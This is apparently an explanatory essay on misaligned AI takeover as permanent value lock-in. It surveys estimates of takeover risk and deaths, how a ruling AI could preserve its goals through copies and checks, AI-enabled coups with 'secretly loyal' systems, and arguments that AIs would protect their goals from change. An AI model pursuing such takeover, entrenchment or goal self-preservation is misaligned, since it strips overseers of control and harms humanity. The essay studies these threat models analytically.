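# Misaligned AI takeover as permanent value lock-in

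## Why count an AI takeover as lock-in and not only as an extinction risk?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended) gain control of the world against human wishes. Writers often list it with engineered pandemics and nuclear war as a way humanity could die out. After a takeover, everyone might die and leave no civilisation behind, or the AI systems might carry on running factories, doing research and perhaps settling other planets, with or without living humans. In the second case, a civilisation would still exist, pursuing goals that people did not choose.

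The philosopher Will MacAskill emphasised this second possibility in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his book on the moral importance of the far future, and again in later work for the research organisation Forethought. He treats AI takeover as related to human takeover, in which one person or a small group seizes control of the world with the help of AI that obeys them. Either way, a single set of values could end up governing everything for a very long time, which is usually called lock-in.

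### What "lock-in" means

MacAskill takes his preferred definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Under its definition of lock-in, there is notable uncertainty before a certain time about how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run. After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability.

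Global value lock-in is the same idea applied to values. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much narrower set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. Lock-in need not last forever, but it must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is. A case that ends after a billion years, when the civilisation runs into aliens, can therefore count.

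The general definition of lock-in includes human extinction as an example. Extinction doesn't fit naturally under the narrower definition, since an empty planet has no powerful actors to hold values. A takeover fits much better, because governments, companies, religious movements and AI systems with many different aims might come out on top before it, while only the AIs are powerful afterwards. The narrower definition also requires that nobody adopts outside values later, which a takeover alone doesn't guarantee. For that, the AIs' goals must resist value drift (unintended change over time), and the AIs must form something like a dominant institution, an organisation with uncontested military and economic power that aims to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues argue at length that this is feasible for AI that people have successfully aligned with a chosen goal, and they discuss misaligned AI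 mainly as the likely alternative if alignment fails.

It is unclear whose uncertainty counts in the definition of lock-in. If an AI took over tomorrow, people might have no idea what it wanted, and they would become more uncertain about the future. To judge whether an institution is stable, the same authors imagine a hyper-informed observer who has seen the histories of millions of civilisations like ours. The definition of lock-in seems to need the same observer, who could predict the likely outcome from the AI's goals even if the people living through the takeover could not.

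In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had instead described lock-in as the point where key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues rejected this definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change and which options they count as having. That is hard to specify when someone has built the ruler to dislike certain changes. An AI in charge of the world might be able to rewrite its own goals but never want to. On Ord's wording, it is hard to say whether change is impossible in that case. On the probabilistic definition, the case is plainly lock-in because change is so unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues admit that a drawback of the probabilistic definition is that it puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions in the same category as a thoughtful society that has reflected for ages,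 remains open to argument and probably won't change its mind.

By 2025 MacAskill had grown wary of the term "lock-in". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he observed that lock-in has no clear boundary with lesser degrees of influence on the future, and in Forethought's collected edition of the essays he added that the term had confused readers of his drafts. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", for effects that meet three conditions: they could easily have gone otherwise, they last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change the expected value of the future.

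### "Which civilisation continues"

In the book, the argument about AI takeover occupies a small part of pages 83 to 87. MacAskill begins with people, and with the ways they might use AGI to entrench their own values. Then he turns to AIs that take power for themselves. This need not be the sudden rise of one superhuman machine: in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill noted that the change could be gradual and that many AIs might take over together. (If they had very different goals, the set of surviving values might not be all that narrow, even with every human value outside it.)

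He argued that takeover should be kept apart from extinction because a takeover need not kill everyone and, even if it did, the AI agents would carry civilisation on. He concluded that what is at stake in the arrival of advanced AI is "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues". He called it an open question how good or bad an AI civilisation would be.

Ryan Greenblatt's guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) are the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the first claim. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they gain it through deals with humans that they then honour. He expects about half of the people alive at the time to die in such a takeover, and puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25%.

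AIs with no motive to spare humans would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for material. Working around humans would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough to save them. Greenblatt thinks such a preference is about 85% likely, either because the AIs care a little themselves or because some other party, such as aliens they later meet, would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that the preference would not be enough, for instance because rival AIs were racing each other and could not risk the delay. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that slight motives exist and suffice. After adjusting for stronger motives and other factors, he attributes about 15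 percentage points of extinction risk to industrial expansion, about 5 to the violence of the takeover and about 4 to AIs that actively want people dead.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and one reader replied that the chance of AIs caring even a little about humans was at most 10 to 15%. If that figure is right, extinction would be the usual result of a takeover, but MacAskill's second claim would still hold. The largest single route to extinction in Greenblatt's breakdown is industrial expansion, in which an AI civilisation grows over the places where people lived and continues after everyone has died.

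Some of MacAskill's writing classifies AI takeover as lock-in, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists it as one of several "grand challenges", with separate entries for mechanisms that concentrate power and for mechanisms that lock in values. The two positions are compatible if takeover is a way lock-in can happen rather than the lock-in itself.

### A problem for sceptics about the far future

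The distinction matters most in answering the many people who think nobody can predictably improve the very distant future. Plant (2023), reviewing William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, complained that the book contains no convincing historical example of anyone doing so, and judged the far future to be beyond human reach. A popular compromise makes an exception for extinction. On this view, the effects of everything else fade over the millennia, but an extinct species stays extinct, so preventing extinction is the only worthwhile long-term project.

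Someone who accepts the compromise and counts AI takeover as extinction will conclude that preventing takeover is worthwhile too. In the second section of *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that this doesn't follow, because a takeover would probably leave a growing civilisation behind. To call that outcome bad for the long run, one has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one, and the sceptic said nobody could make judgements of that kind.

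A little algebra makes the structure plainer. Let *H* be the expected value of a future that humans lead, *A* the value of one that AIs lead, and zero the value of an empty universe. Then, setting aside the harm to people alive at the time:

Long-run loss from AI takeover = *H* − *A*

Extinction by some other cause, an engineered plague for example, is different, because something else might eventually fill the gap. Let *q* be the chance that it does and *R* the value of whatever civilisation then arises:

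Long-run loss from extinction = *H* − *qR*

MacAskill gives rough figures for estimating *q*. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species will develop intelligence and technology in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. If none does, he puts the chance that aliens eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Setting both probabilities to exactly one half gives *q* = 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. This figure is only an illustration, because if the catastrophe also killed the other mammals, only the alien possibility would remain and *q* would fall to about 0.5.

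A consistent sceptic, who has no view about which civilisations are better, would set *A* and *R* equal to *H*. Extinction then reduces the long-run sum by a quarter of *H*, which is 75% less than if there were no replacements, the discount MacAskill himself mentions. Takeover doesn't reduce the sum at all, even if the AIs kill everyone, because their own civilisation replaces ours at once and, according to a footnote in the Forethought collection, would plausibly keep aliens out as well.

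MacAskill suspects that his readers, like most people, will want to say that *A* is lower than *H*. He then asks why they should feel entitled to that opinion but not to an opinion on whether American or Chinese world dominance would lead to a better future. An AI takeover and world dominance by one country are both events that might fix the character of civilisation this century without ending it. One answer is that any two human-led futures resemble each other far more than either resembles an AI-led one. MacAskill replies that even if this is true, human-led futures probably still differ enormously in value.

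The argument is about consistency, and MacAskill doesn't rule out one consistent reply. A sceptic can accept that there is no long-term reason to prevent takeover and still oppose it for the sake of people alive now, who don't want to be killed or ruled by machines. Plant comes close to this position when he lists AI among the things people already have reason to care about, whatever they think of the far future. But the sceptic can't claim that takeover has the same astronomical stakes as extinction if civilisation continues afterwards.

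### Lifland's reply

The forecaster Eli Lifland objected to the book's treatment within weeks of its release. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland (2022) agreed that some takeovers would leave people alive but thought this mattered little in practice. He was 90% confident that more than nine in ten misaligned takeovers would either cause extinction or have practically the same effect by destroying humanity's potential. He thought it at least 95% likely that the resulting civilisation would be bad, because there are very many possible sets of values and a world optimised for most of them would contain almost nothing that humans care about. He also criticised the chapter for discussing aligned AI first when nobody yet knows how to align an AGI.

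Much of this is compatible with what MacAskill said. A takeover could have "practically the same effect" as extinction because the AI's civilisation would have almost no value (*A* close to zero), even though that civilisation would exist. MacAskill's description therefore still holds, and the case for preventing takeover still rests on a comparison between civilisations. Lifland disputes that the "open question" is open. If he is right, MacAskill's distinction should hardly change anyone's priorities.

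It might alter them a little, in an odd direction. If *A* is zero, a takeover loses the whole of *H*. If other species and aliens would build futures as good as ours, ordinary extinction loses only a quarter of that, and takeover is four times as bad because the AIs occupy space that a better civilization might have had. But a person who thinks good values are that rare should probably expect little from aliens either. If *R* is also zero, the two losses are equal, which is roughly where Lifland started. How low *A* is, and whether a dictator's future would be any better, is a separate dispute.

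### How likely is a takeover?

MacAskill put misaligned takeover at around 3% this century in an endnote to the book. Lifland put it at about 35%. He got there by multiplying six conditional estimates, following a breakdown by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith:

| Step, each assuming the ones before | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI capable of overpowering humans is feasible by 2100 | 80% |
| Strong incentives exist to build and deploy it | 85% |
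| Safe versions are much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones | 75% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the rows gives 35%. The last row is a judgement about value, and without it the chance of takeover is slightly higher, about 37%. Lifland said his estimate could end up anywhere from 10% to 90%.

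MacAskill's and Lifland's risk estimates differed partly because they disagreed about timing. Lifland inferred that MacAskill gave transformative AI, roughly AI that remakes the economy, only about a 33% chance of arriving by 2100, while Lifland himself gave it 80%. If it arrived, MacAskill's implied risk estimate was about 9% and Lifland's about 44%. The disagreement about timing has since shrunk. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill called the probability of AGI this century high and cited a forecasting site's figure of 90% as a rough guide. Applying his old 9% to the new timing would give about 8%, though he has not endorsed that estimate.

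The essay doesn't estimate the probability of a takeover, but MacAskill gives a broader estimate. He expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning the spread between the good and bad outcomes still possible, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from things other than extinction or AI disempowerment, so those two together would account for less than a sixth of the original variance.

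More recent warnings have much shorter horizons. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He added that the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano's definition of takeover doesn't require anyone to die. It requires that AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and that people who try to stop them fail. He thinks many deaths are reasonably likely, but he would call the result terrible even without them because it would end human self-determination. Days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

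Assessments of existing AI systems are less alarming. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment to be low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgment for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Working only from the company's internal report, they agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement therefore offers limited reassurance about the models companies have yet to build, which are the ones that alarm Christiano. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they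 had already crossed an early warning threshold.

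## Could an AI that seized power keep its values in force for millions of years?

The feasibility argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is about aligned AI. An AI that seized power would start from a position that is better in some ways and worse in others.

### The argument for aligned AI

A written constitution is a poor way to store values, because its words are ambiguous and its drafters eventually die. With AGI, founders could instead store a whole mind, such as an AGI that understands and shares their values or, if the technology arrives, a computer emulation of a human brain. When an unforeseen question came up, their institution could run the stored mind and ask it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

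A stored mind is a digital file, so the institution can copy it exactly, keep the copies far enough apart that no single disaster destroys them all, and repair damage by comparing them. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about this step. They think even very nuanced values could last far into the future with no loss of information.

The AIs that do the daily work are harder to keep constant because they have to learn, and learning might change what they pursue. To catch such value drift, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original mind to examine the working AIs and replace any whose values have changed. Finnveden and colleagues think that, with enough investment, an institution like this would very probably stay faithful to almost any chosen values until an outside force stopped it or those values required it to stop.

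To deal with outside forces, they imagine a dominant institution whose workers, soldiers and police are all AIs. It would need no human helpers who might strike or mutiny, and it could find and suppress rivals while they were still weak. They think it could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They are less sure about longer periods, and give at least a 20% chance that a society could be kept stable for a trillion years. They make exceptions for a powerful alien civilisation and for when usable resources run out.

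### How far copying helps

Suppose the institution keeps several copies of the mind and compares them at regular checks. The majority version wins, and the institution repairs any copy that differs. Suppose also that each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, which is far worse than ordinary data storage. With three copies, the vote can fail only if at least two are corrupt:

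3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The same calculation for larger numbers of copies gives:

| Copies | Chance that one vote fails | Chance of any failure in a million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.001% | Nearly 100% |
| 11 | 4.4 in 10 billion | 0.04% |

With one check a year, eleven copies would probably keep the mind intact for a million years. Twenty-one would keep it intact for a trillion years, with a total risk of failure of about 0.003%. On these assumptions, adding a few copies enormously extends how long the mind can last.

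The weak assumption is that the copies fail independently. A bug in the comparison software, or a saboteur with access to all the sites, could corrupt every copy at once. If the chance of such an event is one in a million at each check, the chance of at least one in a million checks is about 63%, no matter how many copies there are.

Storing files far apart and on varied hardware can make them less likely to fail together. This helps less with running minds, because identical minds tend to draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. If one copy abandoned its values after hearing an argument, any other copy that heard it probably would too. The institution could shield the fresh copies from such arguments, but a copy must learn something about a dispute to judge it.

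Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found a small version of this problem. They told AI agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while other messages pressed them to favour low-emission companies. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and showed them the record of its drift. Several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Reading a weaker agent's record was enough to make the others drift, without any retraining. An AI auditing other AIs would also have to read their records, so it might drift in the same way.

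### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson's review for Overcoming Bias appeared in August 2022, two months before *AGI and Lock-in*, so he was responding to the shorter argument in MacAskill's book. He objected that immortality doesn't produce stable values, since firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values still change. Software doesn't age, but it "rots" and people keep altering it. He also doubted that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module, insulated from the rest of its thinking.

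The best reply is that an AI system could be compared with an exact copy of the original and restored, which a firm can't do with its founder, so Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on immortality alone. Old software usually stops working because the machines and programs around it have changed, even though the stored file may still be identical, bit for bit. An institution that controlled its own hardware could keep running the file. It also wouldn't need a separate module for values if it kept the entire mind.

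This reply doesn't fully answer Hanson's worry, because a mind from year zero might understand very little about the world of year one million. Someone would have to brief it, and the obvious candidates are the working AIs whose loyalty it is supposed to check.

Hanson also thought that only one scenario in the book, "foom", could put a single power in charge of the world. In this scenario, which he considers unlikely, one AI improves itself so quickly that it outstrips everyone else. MacAskill's later essay for Forethought describes a more gradual route, "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that could hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more, and so on.

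If a government's first term lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, seventeen terms cover more than a million years. A government with a 99% chance of surviving each term has about an 84% chance of surviving all seventeen. If every term lasted ten years, it would need to survive 100,000 of them and would almost certainly fail. The argument depends on whether a regime can keep lengthening its hold on power. MacAskill gives reasons to think it can, such as better forecasting and fewer disruptive inventions as technology matures, but he has no historical case of a regime that did so for long.

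The escape velocity argument also takes the first ten years for granted. It doesn't explain how one government, or one AI, came to rule the world, so Hanson can accept it and still think takeover is unlikely. The definition of lock-in already allows for his remaining point, that rival aliens would arrive in roughly a billion years.

### What changes when the AI is misaligned

Finnveden and colleagues assume that people have solved a simple form of the alignment problem, and they decline to discuss stable institutions after an AI takeover. Anyone who cites them as evidence that a misaligned AI's rule would be permanent would need to show that their conclusions also apply to that case.

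Error correction would let a misaligned AI store and copy itself accurately, since it works on any file, whatever goals the file encodes. The AI would also have one advantage over a human dictator. A dictator who wants machines to enforce his values must first solve the alignment problem to get those values into the machines, while an AI that wants enforcers with its own values can copy itself.

Copying might not preserve an AI's goals if they refer to the AI itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that ends up wanting to maximise the metal it bends. An exact copy would want to maximise the metal *the copy* bends, and the two would compete for steel. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common because training normally rewards a system for what it does itself.

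What an AI treats as "itself" may also depend on training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that extra training on dialogues containing different self-descriptions changed models' stated preferences about modification, replication and the design of their successors. Some variants became more willing to approve copying themselves. The models only answered hypothetical questions, so it is unclear whether they would act the same way. If they would, an accident of training might determine whether an AI sees its copies as working with it or competing against it.

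A misaligned AI would also have to want to preserve its values. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates the usual argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect that goal from change, because a future version with a different goal would stop working towards the original one.

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal will no longer achieve it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. On their view, the agent never acts irrationally. If they are right, we can't infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it will protect its values. But protecting a goal is still normally a good way to achieve it, and an AI that had carried out a long plan to seize the world would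 presumably have kept some goal fixed along the way.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, arguing that language models have no goals of their own to guard. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and he thinks their values come from that need, whereas language models take their goals from users' prompts. His argument is mostly a reason to doubt that a takeover would happen. If one did happen, because a prompt had led a model to seize power or because later systems worked differently, an AI with no drive to maintain itself might not keep checking its values for a million years.

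### Would the AI have an alignment problem of its own?

An AI that had just taken over might want to become more capable by retraining itself or building a successor. Salib argues that it would then face the same danger humans face now. Giving the successor the same training objective wouldn't guarantee the same goals, because AIs often learn to value things that merely correlated with reward during training. The metal-bending AI might train a successor on the original paper-clip objective, but the successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting, which would be a disaster for the first AI. The first AI also couldn't easily copy its real goals across, since they are spread over billions of parameters that it may be unable to interpret.

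Salib therefore thinks that whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. An AI that gained the abilities from easiest to hardest would hold off on improving itself until it had solved alignment. (He says an AI's "fear" of its successors may be a metaphor for how it would behave.) He predicted that AI progress would plateau at roughly human-level ability if the decision were left to the AIs. No such plateau has appeared, but companies still decide which models get built.

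Salib made his argument to lower estimates of existential risk, but it supports lock-in when applied to the period after a takeover. An AI that refuses to improve itself before the takeover may lose to a rival that risks doing so. Once it has taken over, if it has no rivals, it can spend centuries working on alignment before it builds a successor, or never build one. The abilities that let it take control from humans might well be enough to keep control, at least on Earth.

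Others think successors would be less of an obstacle. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs as capable as humans could build successors only slightly smarter than themselves, check that they were trustworthy, and repeat the process. The essay is about AIs working on humanity's behalf, but a misaligned AI could try the same thing. Even so, if each step had a 0.1% chance of a serious slip, the chance of at least one slip over a thousand steps would be about 63%. By then the original AI would be a weak safeguard, because it would be judging something far more intelligent than itself.

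The risk that upgrades will change the AI's values should eventually ease. If technology reaches a ceiling, as MacAskill expects it might, the AI would need only a limited number of upgrades, and most of the risk would come in the early period of rapid improvement. An AI that got through that period with its goals intact could go back to the easier task of storing and checking them.

In *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?*, a commenter points out that an AI could inspect itself and experiment on its own copies far more thoroughly than humans can. It might also accept a successor that shared only its more important goals if that gave it more power. Repeating this could still end in lock-in, but the final values might differ considerably from those of the AI that took over.

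### One ruler or many

Keeping values in force is easier for an AI in sole control. If several AIs with different goals shared power, any that stopped improving itself in order to protect its values might fall behind the rest. Hanson's review for Overcoming Bias treats competition as a separate route to stable values, in which evolution favours whichever values are best at spreading. Those values might last a very long time without matching what any of the AIs originally wanted.

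MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes two ways rivals could preserve their values without one defeating the others. They could sign a treaty and build AI enforcers loyal to it, provided each side could read the enforcers' neural weights well enough to verify their loyalty. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. He suggests this could happen once civilisation spreads to other stars, so that whoever settled a star system first could keep it indefinitely.

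Salib thinks AIs might cooperate more easily than humans, citing work in algorithmic game theory. But to verify each other's enforcers, AIs would need some of the same tools for reading neural networks that, on his account, they lack when they try to align successors. If those tools are developed late, AIs could compete for a long time before cooperating.

### How stable are existing models' values?

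Recent studies of language models give some idea of how stable a trained system's values are, though nobody can test an AI that rules the world. The results depend on what the researchers change.

Rewording a question makes little difference to a model's decisions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three leading models reversed their decisions on clinical dilemmas less than 9% of the time, on average, when researchers paraphrased the cases. They reversed them 3% of the time when the researchers reran the cases unchanged.

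Changing the task matters much more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video script. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed. For example, the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another could change with the task. The median shift across such trade-offs was a factor of 2.47.

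This complicates the plan of consulting an original mind. Two fresh copies could disagree because they were doing different jobs, even though neither had drifted. The AI could consult every copy in the same setting, but its choice of setting would then help determine which values lasted.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models have steadier values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that later and larger models in the Qwen family had more tightly clustered values, a trend it calls "value crystallization". But when Trhlik and colleagues had models rank countries, the small Llama model was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most.

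In the experiment closest to an AI instructing its successors, Stroganov (2026), *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Each began with a blank prompt, tested its drafts in conversation and left a note for the next version. Across 54 runs, the models kept naming honesty, clarity and curiosity as values, even in one run that went past 100 rewrites.

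The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same underlying model wrote every version within a run, so some consistency was to be expected. Stroganov also measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved. A successor with newly trained weights would be a much harder test. However, none of these experiments gave a model both the motive and the means to protect its values over the long run, which a ruling AI might have.

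### Could reflection erase the difference?

Even perfect stability might matter less if all sufficiently thoughtful minds ended up agreeing on values. A misaligned AI might start with strange goals, reflect on them for a thousand years and arrive at the values that humans would have reached. The same values would then prevail in the end as without the takeover, though they would have been reached in a different way.

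Reflection would change the AI's values only if the AI were willing to reflect and to act on what it concluded. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argues that final values could depend heavily on initial values and on early choices about how to revise them. A person who wants to obey a religious teacher, and wants to keep wanting that, has little reason to make a change that would weaken their obedience. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep its goal could think for a million years about how to achieve it without reconsidering it.

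The six models in Stroganov's experiment came from four companies, but they probably started out with similar values, because all of them had learned from human writing and then been trained to be helpful assistants. The values they shared are therefore weak evidence of convergence. A test of convergence would need systems that began with very different goals and were free to revise them.

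## How does it differ from lock-in by a totalitarian regime?

A human dictator with obedient AI could preserve his values with the same stored minds and regular checks that a ruling AI might use. The two rulers would differ more in how they win power, what they depend on to keep it, and what might make them give it up.

### Why past regimes fell

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons why governments haven't lasted: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete, but they use it to argue that past instability is weak evidence about stability in a world with AGI.

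Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost the Second World War. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Writing for Econlib (2005), he said totalitarian states face a dilemma. They last only if each new leader stays committed to the system, but while they have foreign rivals, they must let future leaders learn from the outside world or fall dangerously behind. A world government would have no outside world, so Caplan considered any movement towards one the great political danger.

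A dictator who used AGI to seize one country would still have to defeat or outgrow foreign rivals. An AI takeover is global by definition, so a completed one would leave no foreign rivals. But an AI that controlled only one country would face the same rivals as the dictator.

Succession is harder for a dictatorship to escape. Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship will one day face a succession crisis, and that the prospect influences the dictator's rule long before the crisis arrives. Torigian (2023) acknowledges in *A Hard Act to Follow* that the successions after Stalin and Mao did bring more reform-minded leaders to power. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. He put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, according to the podcast of the careers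 organisation 80,000 Hours.

The podcast's next guest, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, disagreed. He had used records of past political leaders to model how the risk of losing power changes with age. Authoritarian rulers stayed in power for about 12 years on average, and without ageing they would have lasted only about four years longer. He told 80,000 Hours that few of them die at home in bed, because most are brought down by the powerful people around them.

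If the risk were the same every year, an average reign of 16 years would mean about a 6% annual chance of losing power. Caplan's 80%, over the roughly 65 years between Stalin's death and the interview, implies about a 0.3% annual chance. But the two men were estimating different things. Sandberg's average includes many weak rulers who fell early, when the risk is highest, while Stalin had already survived those years and killed many of his rivals.

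Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the dictator still has human generals and ministers. Ending ageing helps him little because one of them will probably remove him first. If loyal AIs replaced them all, ageing would be one of the few remaining threats to his rule, and ending it would matter much more. Ending ageing may already be starting to matter more to dictators. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. One explanation he examines is that dictators have become better at avoiding removal.

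AGI might help a dictator live longer, or let him leave a digital version of himself in charge. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill says such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But the copies would presumably share Stalin's suspicion of colleagues and desire to be in charge. Stalin might do better with AIs that wanted to obey him, although they would need to know whom to obey after his death.

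An AI ruler wouldn't age. Its nearest equivalent to succession is an upgrade, which could change its goals, as Salib described. But an AI with no rivals can put off an upgrade for longer than a dictator can put off death, unless medicine improves enormously.

New technology has often changed which values prevail. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. But Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an invention could bring down a ruler who was already dominant and had any number of loyal AIs, because no small faction could gain a large enough advantage from it. That reasoning applies equally to a dictator and an AI ruler. They differ in that a dictator could leave his own mind unchanged as technology advanced, though he would have to rely on AI advisers he understood less and less, while an AI ruler would have to change itself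 to keep up.

AGI would help a human ruler most by protecting against rebellion. Tom Davidson of Forethought told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled the cliché that "no person rules alone", since even Vladimir Putin can't collect the taxes and hold the guns himself. AI soldiers and officials could do both without ever changing sides. Ordinary citizens might rebel without help from the army or police, but they would have little chance against a much stronger state.

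A dictator's subjects might not want to rebel. MacAskill points out that most of the population after AGI will probably be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator could therefore create a population that sincerely approved of him. If he knew that nobody would ever rebel, he wouldn't need to watch or control anyone, so a permanent dictatorship need not be totalitarian.

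An AI ruler would need human approval less than a totalitarian regime does. Its soldiers and workers would be copies of itself or other AIs, and the danger to its rule would come from their drifting from its values or competing with one another. Early on, it might still be vulnerable to a labor strike if people were running the power stations and chip factories it depended on.

Lock-in escape velocity would let either ruler remove these weaknesses gradually. Finnveden and colleagues add that a ruler could secure power first and decide much later which values to make permanent. However, a human ruler has a deadline that an AI does not, because he ages. If he takes over at 50 and his secure periods last ten, twenty and forty years, the third will run from age 80 to 120, so he would have to solve ageing or succession before that period was far along.

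### Obedient and disobedient AI

A dictator who relies on AI to seize and hold power needs it to obey him, whereas an AI takeover requires AI that doesn't obey. Technical progress that makes one of these outcomes less likely could therefore make the other more likely.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could get the control they need. If robots replaced soldiers, a head of state might gain personal control of the armed forces by having the robots put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with obedient AIs and have them make all its later systems "secretly loyal" to him. Those systems might eventually run the military. A small group of executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves, which would give them better strategic advice and stronger cyber capabilities than anyone trying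 to stop them.

AIs could take over in much the same ways that they could help a person seize power, except that they would keep the power themselves. Secret loyalty falls between these two cases. An AI that secretly serves one executive is misaligned from the company's point of view, but it is doing exactly what that executive intended.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents AI takeover and human takeover as two sides of a dilemma. The paper assumes an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If the AI's goals differ from those of its makers, it will probably have a reason to take power, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it faithfully serves a group of people, they can use it to dominate everyone else. They couldn't rely on it to carry out a long and complicated plan without at least some alignment. Better alignment would therefore tend to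 reduce the risk of AI takeover and increase the risk of human takeover.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that aligning the AI with everybody's interests would solve this problem in principle, but they worry that the methods for giving an AI good goals can also give it bad ones. For example, training on human feedback can steer a model towards many kinds of behaviour, and a small amount of further training can undo earlier safety training. A company or government with full access to the AI could therefore change whose interests it serves.

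An AI firmly committed to resisting misuse might refuse to help a regime seize power. But safety researchers often want AI to be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by humans, so that people can fix it if its goals turn out wrong. Whoever controls the retraining of a corrigible AI can also turn it to new purposes, so corrigibility makes a human takeover easier even though it protects against an AI takeover.

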